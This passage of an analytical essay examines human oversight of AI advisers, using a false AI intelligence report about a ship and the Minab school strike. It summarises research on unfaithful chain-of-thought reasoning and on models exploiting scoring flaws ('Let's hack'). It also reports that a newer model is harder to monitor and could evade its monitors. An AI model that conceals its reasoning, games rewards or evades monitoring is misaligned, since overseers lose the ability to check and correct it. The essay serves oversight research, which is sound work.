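The incident can also be read in a more reassuring way, because people examined the evidence, found the mistake and stopped the operation before anyone acted on the water. The Maritime Executive calls the outcome "merely a misuse of resources". Townhall's *A False Intelligence Report Nearly Started a War With China* (2026) concludes that human judgement is indispensable and that AI should remain an assistant.

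This argument has some merit. The officials who intervened evidently had the power to stop the boarding, enough information to see why they should, and the will to do it at a late and awkward moment. An autonomous system acting on the same false claim might not have given anyone that last chance to intervene. It also helped that a boarding takes time to prepare. An elementary school in Minab, Iran, was bombed on the first day of the war, probably because of outdated data, and there was no comparable chance to correct that mistake afterwards.

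Still, one success is weak evidence that the check is reliable. Suppose it catches either 90% or 50% of such errors, and both rates seem equally likely at first. After one catch, the probability that the rate is 90% rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%. One of CNN's sources also said this was not the first time an AI tool had produced false information within the intelligence community. Nobody has published how many of those errors people caught, or how late.

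The reason for the closer look matters more than its success. If commanders must always go back to the evidence before a boarding, the safeguard worked as designed, though uncomfortably late. If the check happened only because one officer was suspicious, the next false report may reach a less suspicious officer. Townhall credits an analyst at Special Operations Command with finding the error. But Ynet and Hindustan Times say the analyst there wrote the report, and a CNN reporter credited "officials" in a post, so Townhall may have confused the report's author with whoever found the error. Keating wrote on 2 October that CNN's report does not make clear how the error came to light.

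CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying either. Townhall writes that the supposed nuclear material was meant for Iran, but according to The Straits Times, CNN did not specify the ship's destination. It is therefore unclear how urgent the boarding would have been even if the report had been true. Ynet's detailed account mentions no inquiry and no consequences for anyone who wrote, approved or acted on the report. The military's use of AI continues to grow. In the week of Keating's article, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to oversee the deployment of drones and AI.

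## Do an adviser's stated reasons help people catch its errors?

Suppose the analyst had asked the chatbot why it thought the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. It would probably have given a fluent answer that cited a line of the manifest and a plausible use for the goods. Such an answer helps to catch an error only if the stated reasons are the ones that led to the conclusion and reading them makes people better at spotting mistakes.

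Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control. A long, sensible explanation may strengthen that illusion by making readers feel they have checked the advice.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can't simply read a language model's real reasons off its internal calculations. They usually test faithfulness by planting a reason and looking for it in the text:

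1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask the question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model now answers C and did not before, they conclude that the hint changed the answer. They set all other cases aside.
4. They check whether the model's chain of thought mentions the hint.

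The faithfulness rate is the share of changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint. If hints change 200 answers and the reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of them, the rate is 25%.

The best-known results come from Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which tested how often models' reasoning mentioned hints they had used to reach their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the study's faithfulness rates as 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length is not a sign of faithfulness. When training made the models use hints more often, their reasoning still mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

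Those models are now old. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in about 70% of these cases. The rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size.

It is too early to call this progress. DeepSeek-R1 was given both tests and scored 75% in Young's, nearly double its earlier result. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed in the meantime, and that the newer test used a broader definition of what counts as mentioning a hint. The score also depends on how the text is graded. Young mainly used another AI model as the grader, and took a second measurement with a mix of keyword rules and three further models.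 For Qwen3.5-27B, the first method gave 68% and the second 99%. A government should therefore ask how a supplier measured a figure such as "90% faithful".

How often the model's reasoning mentioned a hint also depended on the kind of hint. It did so 79% of the time when the hint was presented as coming from a stolen answer key, 54% when it was a professor's opinion, and 36% when it was a claim that the model had given the same answer before. The last two are the most like ordinary government business. A proposal may note that the prime minister already favours a phased water charge, and the UAE's adviser is supposed to relate new topics to past Cabinet decisions. Either could change a recommendation that the adviser then justifies entirely in terms of prices and crops.

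Ministers would probably read the adviser's final answer rather than its chain of thought, which makes things worse. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), examined 10,506 cases in which models had followed a misleading hint. In 55% of them, the chain of thought contained words related to the hint but the answer did not. In another 12%, neither did. Someone who read only the answer would therefore have seen a trace of the hint in about a third of cases. These figures are approximate because the method searches for keywords, but that can't explain so large a gap between the chains of thought and the answers.

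The hint method tests only short questions with one right answer and one planted influence. A policy recommendation has hundreds of influences, and nobody knows in advance which of them should appear in the reasoning. Faithful reasoning can also be wrong. If the chatbot misread the ship's manifest, its chain of thought may have faithfully reported the misreading as a fact about the cargo, and a reader would have caught the mistake only by opening the manifest.

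### The chain of thought as a warning system

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), some 40 researchers from AI companies, universities and the UK's AI Security Institute nevertheless argue that developers should protect the chain of thought. They accept that it is an incomplete record, but want to use it as one safety layer among several. Software would read the reasoning and flag anything suspicious for a closer look, which would be useful even if it missed some problems.

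"Chain of Thought Monitorability" gives two reasons why monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, could work. First, models need to write out long reasoning. Nearly all leading models use the Transformer design, which passes information through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text it writes. The results of later layers can return to earlier ones only through the text, so any long series of steps has to pass through the chain of thought, much as most people need paper to multiply two large numbers. Second, models often write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. In safety tests, models that exploited a flaw in their scoring have written things like "Let's hack" beforehand.

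The argument from necessity is strongest for misconduct that takes a lot of planning, and much weaker for the errors an AI adviser is most likely to make. A model can shrink nine pages about small farms to one vague phrase, or misidentify a cargo, without long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues themselves caution that harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety when the model could have done the task without writing out its reasoning.

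*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats monitorability as a more concrete goal than faithfulness. It proposes measuring whether a reader can follow the reasoning (legibility) and whether the text contains the steps needed to reach the answer (coverage). Both are worth measuring in advice too, but legible and complete reasoning can still start from a false premise.

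Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity fragile because ordinary changes in development could remove it. Training that rewards only correct results may let the reasoning drift away from readable English. Training that rewards reasoning for looking good may make it less accurate, and new designs may let models do more of their reasoning without text. They add that developers who show users the chain of thought come under pressure to make it look safe and inoffensive, which could make it less informative. The paper therefore does not recommend for or against showing it.

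By September 2026 this concern had become more concrete. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model in general use, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can better control what its chain of thought contains and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI concludes that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. The model's system card, a longer technical document, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted by the technology news site The Stack.

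OpenAI adds that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, which is relevant because a better-behaved model has less to reveal. It also says that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI's standard monitorability tests also show the decline, according to a passage of the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

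Model design may also be changing in the way Korbak and colleagues feared. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used looped Transformers in Astra. A looped Transformer runs information through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune they were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might go further until nobody can read a model's reasoning at all. Governments that want to rely on the chain of thought as a safeguard should probably require a readable one when they buy an adviser, and check that it is still readable whenever the supplier changes the model.

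### Explanations make people agree

Even perfectly faithful reasons help only if readers can use them. The first experiments to test this used much simpler AI systems than today's, but they isolate the effect of an explanation more clearly than most later work.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) observed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in all the earlier studies that had reported benefits from explanations, the AI was more accurate alone than together with the people it advised. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and the two together 75%. Under those conditions, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not it helps them think.

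Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its stated confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words for the reviews and a written argument for the logic questions.

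On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. With the AI's recommendation and confidence figure, people were right 89% of the time, and with an explanation as well, 88%. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy in any of the three tasks, even when experts had written them. But on the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer led people to accept more of the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, so they were more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

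The book reviews were a partial exception, because explanations raised accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was wrong about a book. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those mistakes were obvious to people, who then learned to be wary. If so, explanations help most with errors that people could have found without them.

Participants' written comments are consistent with this. Of the comments the researchers classified, 138 mentioned using the explanations. Only 17 described using them to check the AI's reasoning, and 29 described using the highlighted words to skim the review faster. Ministers given a 90-page proposal and a persuasive two-page summary might likewise use the summary to save reading time rather than to check the proposal's reasoning.

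### Persuasive and informative explanations

An explanation is persuasive if it makes people more likely to accept a recommendation, and informative if it helps them tell right recommendations from wrong ones. These effects are easy to confuse because both can raise accuracy.

Suppose an adviser makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Officials either accept a recommendation and follow it, or reject it and do the opposite. The figures below are invented.

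| Explanations | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70 | 10 |
| Persuasive | 72 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 76 | 4 |
| Informative | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 86 | 14 |

Persuasive explanations increase the number of correct decisions from 70 to 76, but officials catch only 4 of the adviser's 20 errors instead of 10. A ministry that measured only accuracy would miss this. If one of the uncaught errors could start a war, the gain in accuracy doesn't justify the added risk. An organisation that wants to know whether its officials provide a real check has to count separately how often they reject wrong advice. One way is to mix in cases to which it already knows the answer.

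Current AI systems are persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by a team that includes staff of the UK AI Security Institute, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than human experts, who included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament. This was true even when the experts chose their topics, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000. The AI also raised more than three times as much money for Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

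The AI's advantage seems to have come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, human experts could match an AI system that had to write at human speed and length. Designers of AI advisers can easily limit both. For example, a cabinet office could cap the case for each option at one page and give every option the same space.

The experiments measured how far people's views moved, not whether they moved towards the truth, and they tested members of the public in conversation, who may be easier to persuade than ministers. But a reader learns little from a convincing argument if the system could have argued just as well for the opposite. Suppose an official thinks a recommendation is 80% likely to be right, and the adviser writes a convincing case for 95% of its right recommendations and 90% of its wrong ones. After reading a convincing case, the official should be about 81% sure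 the recommendation is right (0.8 × 0.95 / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.90)), but most people would probably feel much surer.

### Making people judge first

A procedure can make people engage with explanations when they don't do so on their own. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 online participants to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in pictured meals. A simulated AI gave advice that was right three times out of four. Some participants worked alone, and some saw the advice with an explanation immediately. To encourage the rest to think, the researchers had each of them either answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

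When the AI was wrong, participants without advice found the right ingredient 49% of the time, while those who saw the advice and explanation immediately found it only 8% of the time. Participants in the three designs that encouraged thinking found it 27% of the time, so these designs recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that judging first is better than a simple delay.

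The designs did not improve overall accuracy. Participants were right in about 57% of all cases with them and 56% without. Since participants using them did so much better when the AI was wrong, they must have done slightly worse when it was right, at roughly 67% against 72%. People who stop to think sometimes reject good advice too. That trade-off is reasonable if the errors they catch are serious, but an office under pressure to show results may not want to accept it.

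Participants also tended to put less trust in the designs that made them more accurate when the advice was wrong, and to like them less. An organisation that lets its staff choose the most pleasant interface will therefore probably end up with one of the less safe ones. The benefits of these designs were larger for people who enjoy mental effort.

### What hundreds of experiments show on average

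Results of individual experiments depend heavily on the task, so averages over many of them are useful. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, most of them with older kinds of AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how much results typically vary), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23 standard deviations. Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference.

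Combining people with an AI beat either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. In one experiment, the AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. On spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, and the combination reached only 69%. On identifying birds in pictures, people alone reached 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject well also know when to overrule the machine. If so, a minister who wants an adviser because nobody in the ministry understands groundwater can't rely on the ministry's staff to know when to overrule it.

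These studies are old, but newer ones have found similar results. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI. Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the much smaller set of comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35 standard deviations.

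One new result favours explanations. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI when it explained itself. But the gain is measured against people working alone, so it does not settle whether explanations help people catch errors. If the AI is usually better than they are, explanations that merely persuade them would produce the same gain, as in the table above. This part of the analysis was also exploratory, and only 30 papers were checked by hand at each stage. The analysis included only peer-reviewed papers, so the newest models are probably not well represented.

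These numbers are a fairly strong argument for leaving routine decisions with clear right answers to an AI that has proved more accurate, without human sign-off. The argument is weaker for boarding a ship or deciding who should pay for water, because the averages treat small and catastrophic errors alike and cover only tasks that researchers know how to score. The averages also come mostly from cases where a person reviews a complete recommendation. In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work. An intelligence unit, for example, could have the AI search thousands of messages and an analyst read the ten most relevant without having seen the AI's conclusion.

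### A little knowledge of AI

Experience with AI changes how people treat its advice, but more experience does not always help. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). Participants tried to identify aircraft, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. Those with a little experience relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most.

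Ministries and armed forces that give staff chatbots and an hour of training may therefore move many of them into the most vulnerable group. The adviser's reputation also matters, since participants responded to whether the researchers described an aid as highly competent or less competent.

Soldiers might behave differently from the public. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and trusted the algorithm more appropriately. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain this, but say they cannot prove it.

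Another possible explanation is that the cadets had at least two more years to learn about chatbots' mistakes, since the public survey appeared in 2023. The study also surveyed cadets who volunteered for a tiny amount of course credit, not officers whose superiors were waiting for targets. Still, it gives some reason to think that training can help, which most of the experiments on explanations do not.

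### Uncertainty, evidence and second opinions

Several remedies do not depend on longer or better explanations. The easiest is to state how uncertain the adviser is. Bansal and colleagues found that a confidence figure did as well as any explanation, and some participants developed their own rule, such as following the AI only when its confidence was above 85%. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding a confidence figure to an explanation, and the 2024 meta-analysis found none on average. A figure also helps only if it is accurate, meaning that an adviser that claims to be 80% sure is right in about 80% of those cases. This is hard to check for rare events such as riots.

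Bansal and colleagues also tried a version that argued for the alternative answer whenever the AI was unsure. People followed uncertain advice less often, as intended, but were no more accurate overall, evidently because doubting a recommendation is easier than finding the right answer.

Instead of an argument, an adviser could show evidence that people can check. For the ship, it could have shown the relevant line of the manifest, as part of the provenance record. None of these experiments tests this directly. The closest test is the highlighted words in the reviews, which pointed to real evidence but did not improve accuracy, perhaps because people used them as a reason to read less. Checkable evidence probably works best when checking takes seconds and is somebody's specific job.

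A second adviser can help if its errors are independent of the first one's. If each is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, they will disagree on about 32, including 16 of the first adviser's 20 errors. Officials could concentrate on those 32 and would miss only four errors. Comparing two advisers that share a model would probably reveal far fewer errors.

*Why Humans and AI Assistants Need Relationship Advice*, an article from Canada's Smith School of Business, describes a study in which showing people a second opinion alongside the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance but made them reject more good advice. When people could choose when to ask another person, over-reliance seemed to fall without that side effect. But someone who has no doubts will not ask, so a rule could require a second opinion for the most serious decisions and leave it optional for the rest.

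According to the same article, groups are more confident than individuals when they overturn a wrong recommendation, and their decisions seem fairer. This should help a cabinet, which already works as a group. But the article gives no figures, and the groups' advantage presumably depends on members having their own knowledge.

### Thinking takes time

Most of these remedies slow people down, and there is little evidence on how well they work under a deadline. Horowitz and Kahn note that earlier research links time limits to greater automation bias, but they proposed no hypothesis about this. Buçinca and colleagues made participants wait but set no deadline.

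*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compared people who saw the AI's advice at once with people who had to make their own judgement first. Under time pressure, seeing the advice at once was significantly faster and in some cases just as accurate. Those who judged first became marginally more over-reliant under pressure, though this probably depended on how much time they had in each phase. A rushed first judgement may be little more than a guess that people readily give up.

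No comparable test of second advisers or group discussion under a deadline seems to exist. It is hard to see how either could work in a few seconds.

When time pressure is a matter of choice, the delay can be less of a burden than it seems, even in targeting. The 30-second wait in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues is longer than the 20 seconds that one Israeli source reported spending on each person marked by Lavender. The wait would add 50 minutes of work for the 100 targets a day described in the same reporting.

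## The Minab school strike: how a wrong target passed human review

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. US databases still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, although a barrier had separated the school from the neighbouring naval base for about ten years. The error passed every human review, unlike the false report about the Chinese ship, which officials caught before anyone boarded the vessel.

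The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), so the public account depends mostly on anonymous officials. Some of them spoke to Bloomberg, whose investigation the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Three sources told CNN how targets were approved, and Straight Arrow News summarises CNN's July report in *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

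Counts of the dead differ. According to Straight Arrow News, Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers died, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for a total of at least 168, more than 100 of them under 12. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* puts the total above 170. Since 168 appears both as the total and as the number of children, somebody may have confused the two.

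### An old list of military sites

Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the naval base inside one compound. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, according to the Los Angeles Times. IBTimes UK's *'Maximum Lethality, Not Tepid Legality'* reports that dozens of people were visible in the courtyard in December 2025.

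At least one US analyst noticed the changes and, in 2019, recorded them in a digital tool not connected to the main targeting database, so the note never reached the people who approved the strike. Staff also reviewed the building several times without updating the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. An automated successor called MARS is years behind schedule. Outdated data was also a problem in Syria in the mid-2010s, when some American target data was 10 or 20 years old.

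The reports disagree about how old the evidence on Minab was. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, says the New York Times found that targeting staff had relied on satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. But images from about 2019 should have shown the fence and the playground. CNN's sources said the intelligence on many targets, including the base next to the school, was more than ten years old. That would fit images taken before the fence went up. If the images were from 2019, someone may have mistaken the school for a military building because the database had led them to expect one.

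### From raw data to an "approve" button

The Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir, sits between this kind of record and a commander's decision. It combines more than 150 data inputs, from satellites and drones to written intelligence reports, into one picture. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) and Defense One (2026) describe the process that it speeds up, which runs roughly as follows:

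1. A commander, for example at US Central Command (Centcom), produces options for attack in particular scenarios.
2. Intelligence staff build the database of possible targets.
3. Planners convert the database into a war plan.
4. Operations staff turn the plan into orders for the units that will strike.

Maven helps identify the most important targets, choose weapons for them and estimate the damage. It also assists with approval up the chain of command, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Chatham House wrote in March that it was unclear how much the military was using the system in Iran. Earlier reports cited by The Decoder said Anthropic's language model Claude, as part of Maven, had suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target.

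Nobody has published the screen on which an officer approved the Minab site. A demonstration of Maven, described in an article that the website ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle reposted, gives some idea of what an approver sees. The presenter could move a "detection" from an overhead image of parked cars into a "targeting workflow" with a few clicks. The screen showed measurements and coordinates, and it let the user choose whether the AI should prioritize distance, munitions or time to reach the target. A map appeared to show the blast radius and the weapons' path. The workflow ended with a blue bar marked "approve" and a green one marked "task executed".

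This information helps an officer decide how to hit a target, but it does not show who uses the building. A blast radius also does not show whether the underlying record is a week or ten years old. Even an estimate of civilian casualties depends on that record, because people inside a building listed as military would probably not count as civilians.

The best argument for Maven is that it gives analysts more time to check. Centcom's spokesperson, Captain Timothy Hawkins, said that AI first screened incoming data so that analysts could focus on verification, according to Jewish World Review's *war games*. But a commander can also use the saved time to strike more targets. An official told the journalist Katrina Manson that Maven had raised the number of targets the US could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, or up to 5,000 with language models, according to the news page *Project maven military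 ai katrina manson*.

### The rush to prepare the first day

The US struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Diplomatic talks had collapsed shortly before, and staff had to assess and approve these targets in "a matter of days", according to The New Indian Express. Officials told Bloomberg that staff took hours to prepare target lists in past conflicts, and that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes.

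Analysts could not refresh every record in time. They started with mobile missile sites and aircraft, which could threaten American forces, and left fixed sites for later. This order made some sense because a missile launcher can move within an hour, but records of fixed sites can also become outdated when a building's use changes completely.

The targeting system contained warnings that some Iranian records were out of date. A senior officer had to approve any such target before it could go on the strike list, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *CNN: Culisele atacului american*. Two of CNN's sources said senior commanders had approved targets for the sake of "expediency" despite the warnings, and that this had contributed directly to the strike on the school. "It was obviously old info," one source said, according to Aydogan's (2026) *US officers ignored intelligence alerts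 before fatal school strike in Iran*.

The officials Bloomberg cited instead emphasised that everyone who reviewed the site remained highly confident that it belonged to the IRGC. The accounts are compatible, because a commander can know that a record is old and assume that the site is still a naval base. If many fixed sites carried the same warning, approving them anyway may also have quickly become routine.

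Two other checks could have helped. The first, target vetting, tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It is optional, and it remains unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab. According to The Decoder, a former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

The second was a review by specialists in preventing civilian harm. The Pentagon had built up teams of these specialists after a drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in August 2021. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut their staff by about 90%. Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one, although Centcom refilled a handful of posts to help with the Iran campaign. No one on the team reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were not mandatory, but officials told Bloomberg that they had become routine.

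Current and former officials quoted in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) thought the full programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the previous year. Their claim covers many strikes, and it is less certain that a review would have caught this particular error. But the work includes mapping the civilians around a target, which would have given a specialist good reason to look at recent images.

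Finally, some Centcom staff expected Maven to point out stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg could not explain where this idea came from. Palantir said that neither the data in the system nor the job of spotting bad intelligence was its responsibility, and that nothing pointed to a fault in its software. People who know the company's contracts added that users often develop expectations that differ from the contract. Staff who believed that Maven checked the age of the data could easily have mistaken the absence of an alert for evidence that the data was current.

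### How long would a proper check take?

Commanders chose the time pressure, at least for a fixed site such as Minab. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an attack, especially when "the operations are launched by choice". The planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before Tehran could respond, which was a reason to strike missile launchers at once but a weaker reason to strike every building on the first day. Commanders could have delayed strikes on buildings with outdated records until someone had looked at a new image.

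If 1,000 targets had to be checked within 24 hours and a careful check took an analyst two hours, the review would take 2,000 hours of work. About 83 analysts would have to be working at any moment, or 250 people in eight-hour shifts. At 20 seconds per target, one person could approve the whole list in less than six hours.

| Time per target | Total work | Analysts at work round the clock to finish in 24 hours | To finish in 5 days |
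|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 4 | 1 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 hours | about 83 | about 17 |

The review times and deadlines are all assumptions because the real schedule is not public. A difficult target may need days, and an empty airfield may need minutes. Still, the five-minute row suggests that there was time for a quick look at a recent image and a public map, even with a long list of targets. Over five eight-hour days, Centcom's original ten-person civilian-harm team could have spent 24 minutes on each target, while the one remaining member would have had less than two and a half.

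The table understates how hard it is to staff the two-hour review. The Pentagon has more than 100,000 Maven users (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), but few of them are trained to validate targets. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, described targeting as a moribund career field and said he could barely find people for it in 2017. He still saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

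The 20-second figure for approvals under Lavender comes from an Israeli source who spoke to +972 Magazine in 2024. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It said its software was a set of tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

Nobody has shown that anyone approved the Minab site in 20 seconds, and the two alleged errors have different origins. Lavender is said to have misclassified people itself, whereas the school's wrong classification was already in a database when it reached Maven. But neither the Israeli check of a target's sex nor an American officer's comparison of the coordinates with MIDB could have revealed the error.

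### The four conditions at Minab

Causal power was the most clearly met of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all had a role in the review, and the commanders could easily have removed the target. A senior officer reportedly also had to make a separate decision about records with warnings.

Epistemic access is harder to judge. Senior commanders who saw a warning knew in general terms that there was a risk and that a new check could avert it, but they did not know that the building was a school. It is unclear whether the lawyers and launch crews saw any warning.

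Having several reviewers offered less protection than it seemed to. Suppose five people review a target and each has a 50% chance of noticing a wrong classification. If they check different evidence and err independently, all five miss the error only about 3% of the time (0.5^5). If they all check the same database record, the chance is close to 100%, because the record doesn't reveal the error. The same problem arises when nine ministers follow one adviser, but at Minab the shared source was a record that nobody had updated.

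There is little evidence on whether the reviewers lacked self-control. None of the officials described them as exhausted or distracted, but even a very disciplined analyst could not have updated thousands of records in a few days.

The will to reduce risk was probably weaker than it should have been. Senior Pentagon leaders repeatedly pressed officers for more targets before the war, according to CNN's sources, and Hegseth had called for "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". An officer who held back a doubtful target shortened the list, which superiors would notice at once, but they would see the benefit of caution only if the doubt turned out to be right. This does not mean that anyone was indifferent to hitting a school.

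### Was the old data or the AI to blame?

Many people reasonably object that the strike was a failure of record-keeping. People classified the site and failed to update its record, and the department's databases could not share data. Officials who described the inquiry traced the error to the old classification, though many journalists had first asked whether Claude hallucinated the target. Staff who reviewed the building before the war, working at a much slower pace, also failed to correct the database. On this view, better AI is part of the remedy. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious sites for a person to examine.

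The error came from stale data, and haste helps to explain why nobody corrected it, so the two explanations do not conflict. If the record had been correct, the school would not have been on the list, however fast the staff worked. Even with the wrong record, someone might have followed up the warning and looked at a new image if the staff had had another week.

It is harder to tell how much of the haste was due to AI. Officers with paper lists and the same deadline could have ignored the same warnings. But they would have struggled to prepare 1,000 targets, and a shorter list might have left out a building of minor importance, though it might still have included it because the IRGC's navy was high on Centcom's list. The clearest sign that AI contributed is that staff expected Maven to find stale intelligence, which gave them a reason not to look for it themselves.

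If this account is right, the Minab strike also failed Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition. Palantir knew that Maven was not meant to find bad intelligence, but did not accept responsibility for the data. Centcom was responsible for the strike, but some of its staff misunderstood what the system did. A correct database would have prevented this strike, but it would not prevent one caused by a different kind of error that everyone assumes the software will catch.

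Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI can speed up such errors when it copies existing military tasks. He thought the biggest risk depends less on whether a human or a machine decides than on whether anyone checks the result afterwards.

### Why Directive 3000.09 does not cover Maven's advice

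Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action. They attribute the lack of scrutiny of these decision support systems to a flawed presumption that the systems preserve human judgement because they shape the use of force rather than carry it out.

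The distinction makes sense for a weapon that might choose its own target in flight. But a Tomahawk flies to coordinates approved by a commander, so the strike on the school could satisfy a rule about who selects the target. The mistake happened earlier, when staff put the building on the target list. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes a broader American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which Kahn thinks can apply to every military use of AI. But that standard is too general to specify how recent a targeting image must be.

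Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to extend the directive so that one named person is accountable for each engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. The extended directive would also require careful human review of each AI-generated target at every stage, preservation of logs and readable reasoning, and legal reviews of the systems.

These four rules would have helped at Minab to different degrees. Logs probably help most after a strike, and the investigators already had computer logs to examine. Readable reasoning would have revealed little if it had only repeated that the site belonged to the IRGC. A named person might have hesitated before overriding a warning, although a senior officer already had to approve such targets. Careful review is the most promising, provided the rule specifies what evidence a reviewer must open, because otherwise five reviewers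 could all rely on the same old record.

### New warnings in Maven

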